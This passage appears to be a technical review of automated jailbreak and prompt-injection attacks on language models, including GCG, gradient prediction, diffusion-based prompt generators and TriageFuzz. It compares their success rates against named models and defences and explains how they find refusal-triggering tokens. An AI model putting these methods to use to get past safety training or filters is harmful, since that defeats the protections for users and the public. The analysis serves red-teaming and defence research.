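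The original tests compared GCG with three earlier methods. The closest was AutoPrompt, which uses the same estimate but picks one position per step and tests all its candidates there. Both methods had a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and 512 evaluations per step. The table gives success rates against Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent:

| Goal | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Produce one exact harmful string | 3 | 57 |
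| Comply with one harmful request | 45 | 56 |
| Comply with 25 requests, using one suffix | 36 | 88 |
| Comply with 100 new requests, using that suffix | 35 | 84 |

The other two methods, PEZ and GBDA, succeeded at most 1% of the time on this model. GCG's large margin over AutoPrompt comes from spreading the same number of tests over all the positions. All three methods compared with GCG also use gradients, so these comparisons don't show how GCG would perform without one.

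### Gradient-chosen against random candidates

In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) ran that control. They were studying prompt injection against models trained to ignore instructions found in data, and wanted to know why GCG did so poorly against one such defence, SecAlign.

The researchers ran two versions of the attack from the same random starting suffix. The guided version drew its candidates from the gradient's shortlist, as GCG normally does, while the unguided version used random single-token swaps. Both versions had 20 adjustable tokens and ran for 500 steps, evaluating 512 candidates exactly at each step and keeping the best. The researchers repeated this for 50 examples. Each example was a user's instruction with accompanying text, into which they had inserted a second instruction to print one harmless word.

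A random search can work here because each step only has to improve on the last. Neither version has to search every possible suffix. A suffix of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 100,000²⁵ possible values, or about 2⁴¹⁵ (the paper misprints the exponent as 450).

For each example, the researchers computed

D = average over starts of (best guided loss − best unguided loss).

A negative D means the gradient did better, and a positive D means random candidates did. They plotted three distributions of D, each averaged over a different number of starts between one and five. As the number of starts increased, the standard deviation across examples fell from 8.4 to 3.5 to 2.5, while the mean stayed near zero, at 0.7, −0.1 and −0.2.

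Because the loss is a logarithm, a gap of 8.4 between two runs means that one suffix makes the target word more than 4,000 times as probable as the other does. With a spread this large, anyone who compared the two versions on a single start could easily conclude that gradients were essential, or that they were harmful.

The averages are more informative. With 50 examples and a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error is about 0.35, so the true mean plausibly lies between −0.9 and 0.5. At −0.9, gradients would make the target about 2.5 times as probable, on average, as random candidates would. At 0.5, random candidates would make it about 1.6 times as probable as gradients would. The test therefore rules out a huge average advantage for gradients on this task, but a smaller, useful advantage is still possible.

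Pandya and colleagues tested only one injected instruction, one target word and one number of candidates per step. They compared the lowest loss each of the two versions reached but gave no success rates. They didn't try jailbreaks, where the target is a longer text and the attack must overcome the model's training to refuse.

Their explanation is that the gradients of this particular loss provide little useful information. Their main attack, which targets the model's attention, still uses gradients to choose candidates.

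### Where the useful swaps rank

If the gradient ranked swaps accurately, most of the helpful ones would be near the top. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) checked this in *ADAPT* on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They used GCG to interpret the model rather than attack it, searching for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model in order to learn what the feature represents.

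For 50 features, researchers went back over the prompts that GCG had passed through and generated new swaps from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest. They recorded which swaps raised the feature's activation and where the gradient had ranked them. The swaps that raised activation were spread almost evenly over the ranks, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

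The large gains matter most because GCG makes only the best swap it finds at each step. But GCG samples evenly from the tokens on its shortlist, whatever their rank. If the same pattern holds for attacks, GCG doesn't use some of the gradient's information, and an attack that sampled more often from the top of the list might do better.

Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. Among these, more of the improvements came from tokens the gradient ranked well. So the gradient estimate helps somewhat to separate promising tokens from unpromising ones across the vocabulary, though it poorly predicts which shortlisted tokens will help at all.

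A third set of candidates came from the model's own next-token predictions. Many of the improvements in this set were at the top of the gradient's ranking, but a second cluster, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom. The gradient systematically underestimated how much these tokens helped, so GCG's shortlist would have left them out.

A broader comparison tested GCG against a version of BEAST, a beam search that uses the model's predictions and no gradients, on 486 features. GCG reached higher activation on 56.4% of them, doing better in the model's early layers but slightly worse in the last ones. ADAPT, the researchers' own method, starts with a beam search and then mixes gradient-chosen swaps with swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of features and the beam search on 84%, which suggests that the two sources of candidates make up for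 each other's failures.

Luck played a large part here too. When the researchers ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the best and worst final activations typically differed by a fifth of the feature's highest recorded activation in ordinary text.

These results may not carry over to attacks. Some features respond to only one token, so gradients give little guidance in finding it, whereas the probability of a target answer usually depends on many tokens at once.

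### Evidence that gradients help

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with an attacker who queried the classifier with random character changes, and HotFlip succeeded far more often. The beam search accounts for part of that margin. Stronger evidence for the gradient's usefulness comes from retraining the classifier on examples from each kind of attack and then attacking it with HotFlip again. Training on random changes lowered HotFlip's success rate only from 98.2% to 95.6%, while training on gradient-chosen changes lowered it to 69.3%. The gradient evidently led HotFlip to weaknesses that random changes seldom reached, though testing with HotFlip favours a classifier trained on HotFlip's examples.

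For larger models, GCG is usually compared with an attack called RandomToken. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) used RandomToken as a baseline against classifiers built from language models with up to 12 billion parameters. RandomToken adds ten random tokens to the input and, if the classifier's answer doesn't flip, replaces all ten with a new random draw, up to 1,280 times. GCG also tested 1,280 candidates on three of the tasks, in ten rounds of 128, but on three others it ran for only two rounds, or 256 tests.

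*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for both attacks on classifiers of film reviews. Each cell in the table shows the rate for RandomToken first and GCG second, in per cent. The R2D2 defence trains the classifier on a growing pool of attacked examples. The last column shows the researchers' own defence, which trains only a small correction to the model's internal values.

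| Classifier | No defence | R2D2 | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 97 | 8 / 58 | 5 / 15 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 98 / 99 | 7 / 35 | 38 / 26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 73 / 97 | 5 / 19 | 14 / 33 |

Random suffixes were nearly enough to defeat two of the undefended classifiers, so a better method could add little. The difference between methods was much larger on classifiers trained with R2D2. In one case random suffixes did better than GCG, which the researchers tentatively attributed to a bias towards positive labels that GCG hadn't fully exposed.

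Unlike GCG, RandomToken has no gradient and can't build on partial success. The second difference could easily account for more of GCG's advantage. Suppose an attack needs a helpful token at each of three positions, and 1% of the vocabulary is helpful at each. Redrawing all three tokens together succeeds once in a million tries. Changing one random position at a time, and keeping any change that helps, takes about 550 tries on average (100 for the first success, 150 for the second and 300 for the third). A gradient that doubled the share of helpful candidates would cut this to about 275.

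In this made-up case, keeping partial gains reduces the work about 1,800-fold, while the gradient only halves it. The unguided search that Pandya and colleagues tested did keep partial gains, so the near-tie they found is compatible with RandomToken's heavy losses to GCG.

Jailbreaks provide better evidence that the ranking itself matters. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TAO-Attack* that GCG's score mixes up the direction of a step with its length. In the earlier example, token B is exactly in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, but token A, which is 45 degrees off, gets the better score because it is further away. TAO-Attack first shortlists tokens by direction alone, using the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. It then samples from that shortlist, favouring tokens with a larger estimated fall in the loss.

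This rule would rank B ahead of A, but it doesn't fix the underlying error. A third token at (3, 3) has the same direction as B and an estimated change of −12, so the rule would favour it over B, even though it actually raises the loss by 6. So the attack still has to measure the exact loss for each candidate.

Xu and colleagues tested the new ranking separately from the rest of their attack:

| Version | Success rate | Average steps |
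|---|---|---|
| GCG's ranking | 55% | 702 |
| GCG's ranking, sampling in favour of high scores | 55% | 687 |
| Direction first | 65% | 620 |
| Direction first, with a new loss | 100% | 261 |

The second row shows that the gain didn't come from the change in sampling. It also suggests that, at least on this task, GCG wouldn't do much better just by favouring the top of its list. The third row suggests that the gradient contains useful information about jailbreaks, because reordering candidates by a worthless score shouldn't make any difference. But Xu and colleagues didn't include a version with random candidates, so we don't know how much the gradient contributes in total.

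The new loss, which penalises refusals that follow the target opening, made a bigger difference than the new ranking. The researchers also stopped using target answers in which the model admits to causing harm. A gradient can only guide the search towards what the loss rewards, and GCG's original loss rewards a suffix that makes the model agree, even if the model then refuses and the attack fails.

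### Why the results differ

The comparisons disagree partly because their baselines leave out different things. RandomToken lacks the step-by-step search, and AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA all use gradients. Only Pandya and colleagues removed the gradient and kept everything else. Their result still has to be reconciled with HotFlip's and TAO-Attack's, and there are three plausible reasons why gradients might help in some settings but not others.

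The first is the number of candidates per step. Suppose 1% of random swaps would make real progress and the gradient raises that share to 2%. With 512 candidates, a step without the gradient finds at least one such swap 99.4% of the time, so the gradient can add almost nothing. With 32 candidates, the number that Cardoso and colleagues used for GCG, the chance is 28% without the gradient and 48% with it. A large enough batch can hide a difference in the quality of the candidates. Pandya and colleagues could test this by repeating their experiment with smaller batches.

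The number of steps is a less likely explanation, because Pandya and colleagues found that the average loss curves of the gradient and random versions stayed close throughout the run. If the gradient had sped up the early part of the search before the random version caught up, the curves would have differed early on.

The task also matters, because the straight-line estimate is probably more accurate for HotFlip than for GCG. HotFlip chose from a small alphabet of characters to attack a small network with four possible answers, while GCG chooses from tens of thousands of tokens to attack a network with billions of parameters, and each swap may change how the model processes the rest of the suffix. The target's defences matter too, since random text often succeeds against undefended classifiers.

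The loss may be the most important of the three. A model trained to ignore injected instructions may give the target word a tiny probability whichever single token changes, and the slope is then little help in predicting which swap would eventually work. Pandya and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, and the jump from 65% to 100% with TAO-Attack's new loss is consistent with it. But none of these studies compared guided and random candidates under two different losses, which would test this explanation directly.

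An attacker with the weights has little reason to skip the gradient. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, which adds less than 1% to the 512 evaluations in each step. Even a small improvement in the candidates would justify the extra computation.

Pandya's finding that random candidates do almost as well as gradient-chosen ones matters more for attackers who can't compute gradients. The unguided search needs only the exact loss of each candidate, which an attacker can calculate from the probabilities the model gives to the target text. If random candidates do almost as well on other tasks, a provider that hides its weights but reveals those probabilities is hiding the information that is less useful to attackers.

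## Predicting gradients instead of computing them

The backward pass is a tiny part of GCG's computation, but it is most of the computation in attacks that take only one or two steps. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) tried to remove it from both kinds of attack by training a predictor to estimate the gradient from the model's internal values. This is the most direct test so far of whether an attacker can use a learned prediction of input sensitivity instead of measuring it.

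### One matrix for every prompt

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. The predictor is

g = Ah + b,

where h is a token's hidden state at an intermediate layer, g is the predicted gradient for that token, A is a matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. Mathematicians call such a formula affine, meaning linear plus a constant. To fit A and b, the researchers ran ordinary forward and backward passes on a set of training prompts, recorded the hidden state and the true gradient at each token, and solved a regression. They scaled each gradient to length one, so the predictor learns its direction and ignores its size.

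The attack then runs the model up to the chosen layer and multiplies by A, skipping the later layers and the backward pass.

The argument for such a simple formula comes from an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. Over random choices of the starting weights, the hidden state and the gradient in such a network jointly follow a normal distribution. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best guess of one from the other lies on a straight line, as in the textbook example of predicting a child's height from a parent's. The same rule for lists of numbers gives

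A = Cov(g, h) Cov(h, h)⁻¹ and b = mean(g) − A · mean(h).

"Best" here means having the smallest average squared error of any formula, including curved ones. The same A and b work for every prompt only if the means and covariances are also the same at every input. Ciosek and colleagues prove this for an artificial embedding built from sines and cosines, which they offer as an illustration, not a description of real models.

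A trained model may not satisfy either condition. The same formulas still give the affine map with the smallest squared error, but a nonlinear map may do better. For example, suppose h is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and g = h². The covariance of h and g is zero, so the best affine map predicts 2/3 for every h, even though h determines g exactly.

Even an optimal prediction can be poor. If h and g were single numbers with a correlation of 0.4, the optimal prediction of g from h would leave 84% of the variation in g unexplained.

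### Attacks on embeddings

The first experiments changed the embeddings of a prompt instead of its tokens. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

Here x is the prompt's embeddings, g is the gradient of the score for a target answer, and ε is a small constant. Every number in the embeddings moves up or down by the same amount. The researchers tested this on harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and left out those that the model answered without any attack.

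| Target | Success rate, exact gradient | Success rate, predicted gradient | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5% | 11.6% | 1.5 | 8.49 |
| Llama-2-7B | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |

On Qwen3-4B, predicting gradients raised attempts per second from 5.1 to 60.5, nearly twelvefold. The success rate fell by almost half, so successes per second rose about sixfold. These timings cover only computing the altered embeddings. Generating and judging the model's answers takes the same time with either method, so the overall gain is smaller.

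Successes per second is a sensible measure for a developer who needs thousands of attacked examples to train on, but it matters less to someone who wants an answer to one particular request. FGSM produces the same altered prompt every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it on a request where it fails. Taking more steps helps, but the predicted gradients do badly when used this way. With ten steps on Qwen2.5-3B, the exact gradient succeeded on 72.1% of requests and the predicted gradient on 18.7%. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that the errors build up from step to step.

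The results were worse on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests, where the researchers tested 50 requests per model. The six predicted-gradient attacks never succeeded on Qwen3-4B or Llama-2-7B, while the best exact-gradient attacks succeeded on 30% and 26% of requests, respectively. On Qwen2.5-3B, using predicted gradients lowered FGSM's success rate from 22% to 4% but raised the rate for FGM, a one-step attack that limits the overall length of the change, from 8% to 22%.

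Training the predictor also takes time. For the FGM embedding attack on Qwen2.5-3B, training took between 159 and 260 seconds, and the predictor then saved about an eighth of a second per attack. Prediction saves time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attacked examples, depending on the training data, while HarmBench's test set has 320 requests. This break-even point includes failed attacks and applies only to this attack on this model.

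Users can't enter an altered embedding into a deployed model. The model's software splits their text into tokens and looks up each token's embedding in a fixed table, so no text can produce an embedding that isn't in the table. Rounding an altered embedding to the nearest one in the table doesn't help, because a small change usually rounds back to the original token. The attack works only for someone who runs the model on their own hardware, and that person could instead retrain the model to stop refusing.

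### Attacks on tokens

A token attack produces text an attacker could send. Ciosek and colleagues ran GCG for 25 steps, using the predicted gradient to shortlist 64 replacement tokens per position. They still computed the exact loss of each candidate before choosing one.

| Target and benchmark | Success rate, exact gradient | Success rate, predicted gradient | Successes per second, exact | Successes per second, predicted |
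|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, JailbreakBench | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The success rates are close throughout, and the confidence intervals overlap. Where any attacks succeeded, the researchers put the gain in successes per second at 2 to 2.4 times. (The table's rounding hides it for Qwen3-4B.)

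A gain that large is surprising for GCG, because skipping the backward pass saves less than 1% of the computation in a step with 512 candidates. If speed depended only on the amount of computation, skipping the backward pass would double it only with one candidate per step. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) identifies evaluating the candidates as the slowest part of GCG and proposes a way to speed that up instead.

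Ciosek and colleagues used their software's default number of candidates, which they don't report. Hardware evaluates many candidates in parallel, so the saving in time can be larger than the saving in computation. Still, the doubling probably depends on a batch much smaller than 512, and an attacker using Zou and colleagues' settings should expect a smaller gain.

The speeds also leave out the computation needed to fit the predictor. For HarmBench, the researchers ran GCG on 80 prompts and recorded 26 suffixes from each run. They then added seven random variations of every suffix, which made 16,640 training examples, each needing an exact gradient. Ordinary GCG uses 25 gradients per prompt, so attacking all 320 test prompts takes only 8,000. The predictor starts to save gradients after about 666 prompts.

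An attacker would have to fit the predictor again for a new model or a new objective, and perhaps after an update to the model. Fitting also requires the target model's hidden states and true gradients, so an attacker without the weights can't use the method unless a predictor fitted to one model works on another. Ciosek and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

### The missing control

Both versions of GCG choose by exact loss, which limits the harm from a poor shortlist, so their matching success rates don't mean that the predictions were accurate.

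The researchers included a random baseline, which succeeded on 5.9% of HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 50.9% for predicted gradients. This baseline filled the suffix with random tokens once and sent it without measuring any loss. The 45-point gap therefore combines the effects of 25 rounds of selection and of the predictions. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that this baseline is not GCG with random candidates.

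The missing control is GCG with random candidates and the same exact-loss selection. Pandya and colleagues ran that comparison on a prompt-injection task and found almost no average difference between random and gradient-chosen candidates. If random candidates also reached about 50% here, neither the exact nor the predicted gradient would be contributing much, whereas a result of only 20% would indicate that the predictor helps.

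A second control would set A to zero, so that every prompt got the same average gradient. If the attack still succeeded as often, the hidden state would be adding nothing, and the attacker could use one fixed shortlist for each position.

The FGM experiments give a further reason not to infer accuracy from success. Here no selection step follows the prediction, and the researchers measured how well the predicted directions matched the exact ones, using the cosine of the angle between them (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation). These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B on HarmBench:

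| Source of the gradient | Cosine with exact gradient | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | 1 | 6.1% |
| Predictor trained on HarmBench | 0.39 | 12.6% |
| Predictor trained on JailbreakBench | 0.33 | 20.7% |

The least accurate gradient succeeded most often. Under a linear approximation, a step of fixed length raises the target score in proportion to its cosine with the exact gradient, so the two predictors should have raised the score 39% and 33% as much as the exact gradient did. But they succeeded two and three times as often as the exact gradient. The most likely explanation is that the score is a poor guide to success, because it measures support for one target token, and raising that support doesn't necessarily produce a harmful answer.

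The predictions do contain some information. In the same experiments, they had the right sign for about 60% of the individual numbers, compared with 50% for guessing, and there were too many numbers for chance to explain the difference. But without a test of random steps of the same length, it's unclear how much of the attack's success came from that information.

### Generators that write the whole prompt

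Another way to save computation is to train a model to write attack prompts, or to use one that already can. Most of these generators learn what successful prompts look like, or propose text and measure the result, without estimating which tokens in a prompt matter.

An early example is *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov et al., 2024), which trains a generator to add a readable suffix to a request. During training, the generator proposes 48 possible next tokens, and the method chooses among them using the target model's loss on an agreeable answer. The generator then learns from the resulting suffixes. The method needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients.

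Paulus and colleagues conclude that token gradients are "not crucial" for finding such prompts, especially readable ones, because the need for readable text already narrows the search. They base this on comparing their attack with AutoDAN, which uses gradients but also has a different loss and number of candidates. The comparison shows that an attack can work without gradients, but it doesn't measure how much gradients would have added.

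Training the generator took about 16 hours on two graphics processors for a target with 7 billion parameters. Each suffix then took one or two seconds, compared with 20 minutes or more for GCG, so training saves time after about 50 requests. With ten tries per new request, the generator succeeded on 87.5% of requests against Vicuna-7B but only 7.7% against Llama-2-7B. The success rate on Llama-2-7B rose to 46.1% when training started from suffixes that an earlier search had produced against another model.

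More recent generators use diffusion language models, which start with blanks or noise and fill in all positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They can generate a token for any position using the text on both sides. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier et al., 2026) uses one to replace the gradient in a GCG-like search. At each step, the attack picks a quarter of the positions at random and uses the diffusion model to generate candidate tokens for them. It then selects which candidates to keep using the target's exact loss combined with a penalty for unnatural text.

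With a one-hour limit, this attack succeeded on 85.4% of 48 requests against a compressed copy of Llama-3-8B, while GCG failed on all. GCG succeeded on 25% against the uncompressed model.

When Turbal and colleagues chose among the diffusion model's suggestions at random, the share of runs that produced the exact target opening fell from 100% to zero. The suggestions were therefore useless without selection, which makes it more plausible that selection also accounted for most of the success of Ciosek's token attacks. Neither study tested selection among random suggestions.

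Some diffusion-based attacks do use information about how tokens influence a model. In *DiffusionAttacker*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the target model's hidden states. As the diffusion model rewrites a request, the attack uses gradients through the target to adjust the draft until the classifier labels it harmless. This requires access to the target's weights. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) instead score candidate tokens by their effect on internal units of a surrogate model.

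At the other extreme is an attack that uses no information about the target at all. A diffusion model trained on ordinary text learns which prompts and replies occur together. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, fixed the reply they wanted and let the model fill in the prompt. If each sample works with probability α, the chance that at least one of N samples works is

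1 − (1 − α)ᴺ.

A generator whose samples work once in 500 tries has an 18% chance of success with 100 samples and a 98% chance with 2,000.

The researchers drew 2,000 samples for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. On three ordinary open models, they found a working prompt for every request. On three models with extra training against attacks, the success rate was 88% to 100%, compared with 1% to 20% for GCG. With 100 samples per request, 53% of requests succeeded on GPT-5, compared with 4% for GCG suffixes computed on a Llama model.

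Generating the samples takes no queries, but finding one that works can take up to 2,000, which a provider could notice. The success rate also depends heavily on the test. Turbal and colleagues measured a success rate of only 22.9% for the same attack on Llama-3-8B, using their one-hour limit, a compressed target and a different judge.

Lüdke and colleagues also tested whether feedback from the target improves the attack. In a guided version, the diffusion model produced eight drafts at each of 100 steps, and the attack used the target's probability for the wanted reply to choose which draft to keep. This takes 800 evaluations of the target per prompt. Given the same amount of computation, guidance did no better than drawing more unguided samples. However, the unguided attack already succeeded on most requests, so there was little room for improvement.

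Learning from the outcomes of whole prompts seems to work better. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) sent the diffusion model's prompts to a target, had a judge score the replies, and trained the diffusion model to prefer the prompts that scored well. It gets one score per reply, with no information about which tokens earned that score. On targets without added defences, the trained model consistently beat the untrained version. When people checked the replies, they found that automated judges had overstated success rates by up to 213%, or about threefold, but the attack still had a considerable lead over its strongest rival in the human ratings.

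## Locating refusal triggers with a surrogate model

TriageFuzz, a jailbreak method from March 2026, estimates which parts of a prompt cause a refusal by analysing an open surrogate model instead of the target. Earlier attacks on text classifiers got similar information by querying the target itself, so their query counts give some idea of how many queries this information takes to get and how useful it is.

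### Word ranking in attacks on classifiers

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) presented TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms until a classifier changes its label. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence as well as its label. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, using one query per word, and ranks the words by how much their removal lowers the confidence. It then goes down the ranking and tries up to 50 synonyms for each word.

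One of the targets was BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers had trained to classify text. Against it, TextFooler used an average of 166 queries on film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words. Ranking therefore took roughly 12% of the queries on short reviews and 19% on long ones, and nearly all the rest were used to test synonyms.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) kept the ranking step, though it masked words instead of deleting them, and used a second copy of BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context. On long reviews, this cut the average number of queries from 1,134 to 454. Both attacks use one query per word for ranking, so the reduction came from better replacements. Ranking now made up almost half of the total, so a ranking method that needed no queries would save a larger share.

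Both teams also tried their attacks without the ranking. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on short reviews fell from 86% to 68%, compared with 11.5% when TextFooler used the ranking. In the BERT-Attack test, on pairs of sentences, changing the most important words first cut accuracy from 85% to 8%. A random order cut it to 20%, and changing the least important words first cut it to 27%. The attack made up for much of the poor ordering by changing more words.

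Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, let a random-order attack continue until it succeeded or ran out of words, and counted its queries. The table shows the success rate against BERT and the average number of queries per successful attack, with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary:

| Texts | Random order | Ranking by deletion | Ranking by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
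| Long business reviews | 53.9%, 118 queries | 54.3%, 238 queries | 53.7%, 94 queries |
| Short film reviews | 53.4%, 24 queries | 54.0%, 40 queries | 53.4%, 24 queries |
| Sentence pairs | 46.2%, 11 queries | 46.7%, 30 queries | 46.9%, 10 queries |

Ranking words by deletion used 1.7 to 2.7 times as many queries as a random order and barely raised the success rate. Its main benefit here was that the attack changed fewer words, 9.4% of a long review instead of 11.2%. Ranking helped more with a larger set of synonyms, where it raised success on long reviews from 72% to 92% but used 364 queries instead of 279.

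An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient ranking without any deletions, so the gradient column roughly shows how many queries a ranking saves when producing it uses none. Compared with a random order, the gradient ranking saved about a fifth of the queries on long reviews and at most one query on the short texts.

Hossam, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Explain2Attack*, tried to rank words by importance without querying the target model or using its weights. They trained a small surrogate network on reviews from a different source to pick out the most informative words, then used its scores in place of TextFooler's deletions. On 215-word reviews this removed about 215 queries, but extra replacement attempts added back about half of them, probably because the surrogate's ranking was less accurate. The total fell from 980.5 to 873.5 queries, and the attack changed 22 words on average,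 up from 19. On short reviews the total rose slightly, from 182 to 184.

(There is also a way to learn a ranking from the target without separate deletions. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) fits a logistic regression to the attacker's earlier attempts, so that past successes and failures show which words to change.)

### How TriageFuzz works

In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) applied the surrogate idea to refusals. They argue that a few tokens in a prompt cause most refusals and that different models refuse for similar reasons, so an open model can be used to find the tokens that trigger refusals in a closed one.

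TriageFuzz uses two models besides the target. The surrogate (Llama-3.1-8B in the main tests) supplies scores. A rewriting model, Vicuna-13B, uses the target's previous reply to generate new versions of the prompt. Both run on the attacker's hardware, so only messages to the target count as queries.

Each token's score is the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to that token in one of the surrogate's attention heads. The researchers switched heads off one at a time and chose the one whose absence most changed how the surrogate represents harmful prompts. The rewriting model groups the high-scoring tokens into one to three phrases and concentrates its changes there.

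TriageFuzz also uses the surrogate to give each whole prompt a refusal score, which comes from a simple classifier trained on the surrogate's hidden states to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When a round of attempts fails, TriageFuzz produces more variants of the prompts with low refusal scores and drops some of the others. The scores can save queries only from the second round onwards, because TriageFuzz doesn't use them to screen prompts before sending them.

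### How far models agree about refusals

To support the idea that refusals transfer, Chen and colleagues computed the refusal score for the same prompts in several models and compared the rankings. The correlations averaged about 0.60 at the first layer and 0.85 at the last, and were often close to 0.90 at the intermediate layer they chose for each model.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the prompts were a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose half are harmful, and two models score every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but their rankings within each half are unrelated. Their overall rank correlation would still be 0.75, and a correlation of only 0.6 within each half would raise it to 0.90. The researchers had also trained each model's classifier to separate these two kinds of prompt. More importantly, the correlation compares scores for whole prompts, and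 two models can both score a request as harmful because of different words in it.

A second comparison has a similar weakness. The researchers reduced each model's hidden states for the harmful prompts to the first singular vector, which has one number per prompt, and found these vectors very similar across models. But their procedure doesn't subtract the average hidden state first, so the vectors may mostly reflect what all the prompts have in common, which would look alike in almost any two models. The choice of attention head relies on the same calculation.

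### Success within 25 queries

The tests used harmful requests from HarmBench and an automatic judge. The strongest baseline in every case was PAIR or TAP, two attacks in which a language model revises a prompt after reading the target's reply. The table gives success rates in per cent:

| Target | TriageFuzz, 10 queries | Best baseline, 10 queries | TriageFuzz, 25 queries | Best baseline, 25 queries |
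|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 70.5 | 46.0 | 96.0 | 74.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 59.0 | 39.0 | 93.5 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 | 28.5 | 88.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 88.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.0 | 53.0 | 94.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.0 | 60.5 | 93.0 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68.0 | 49.5 | 94.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 38.5 | 84.0 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.5 | 6.5 | 80.5 | 28.0 |

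TriageFuzz did better than the baselines on every target at both budgets. On Gemma-7B it reached a 90% success rate with 18 queries, while the best baseline needed 62. Its lead at 25 queries ranged from 11.5 points on the smaller Qwen model to 52.5 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

All nine target models, including GPT-4o (May 2024), date from 2024 or earlier, and the six open ones have at most 9 billion parameters. Newer models may be much harder to attack, since the UK's AI Security Institute has found that some jailbreaks now take experts far longer to find.

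The baselines may also be too weak, because other attacks that ignore token influence can succeed with only a few queries.

Chen and colleagues also tested TriageFuzz with defences added to the six open models. A filter that rejects unnatural text lowered its success rate at 25 queries by at most 3.5 points, because TriageFuzz writes fluent prompts. Llama Guard, a model that checks prompts for harmful content, lowered the rate to between 51.5% and 66%. SmoothLLM, which runs randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results, left it between 68% and 81%. The researchers write that TriageFuzz does better against SmoothLLM than the baselines do with no defence. That isn't true for the Qwen models at 25 queries. TriageFuzz reached 68% and 72.5% on them against SmoothLLM, while the baseline TAP reached 76% and 81.5% without it.

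### How much the token scores contribute

Chen and colleagues compared TriageFuzz with a version that picks the places to change at random, on three targets with 10 to 25 queries. This is a better test of the value of knowing which tokens matter than TriageFuzz's lead over PAIR and TAP, which differ from it in several ways. The guided version consistently did better than the random one and improved faster as the budget grew. The researchers call the gap significant but don't give its size in their discussion.

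The result is good evidence that changing the right part of a prompt helps, but weaker evidence that an attacker needs a surrogate to find that part. In most harmful requests, both people and language models can see which phrase is harmful. The paper lacks a control in which the rewriting model chooses the phrases itself, without any scores. If that version did as well as TriageFuzz, the surrogate's token scores would be adding nothing.

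Two of the researchers' other tests make this more plausible. When they replaced the Llama surrogate with one from Qwen or Mistral, average success at 10 queries fell only from 63.8% to 63.3% in both cases. On Llama-3-8B, the Mistral surrogate did 10 points better than the closely related Llama one. Chen and colleagues take the small effect of changing the surrogate as a sign that refusal patterns are general. The effect could also be small because the scores only confirmed which tokens the rewriting model could already identify.

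Replacing the rewriting model made a much bigger difference. With Gemma3-12B instead of Vicuna-13B, average success at 10 queries rose from 63.8% to 82.5%, and success on Llama-3-8B rose from 42.5% to 77%. The average gain of 18.7 points is close to TriageFuzz's 21-point average lead over TAP at 10 queries, so the choice of rewriting model mattered nearly as much as the choice of attack. The paper describes TriageFuzz as robust to the choice of rewriting model. That fits the results at 25 queries, where most attacks had succeeded anyway, but not the results at 10.

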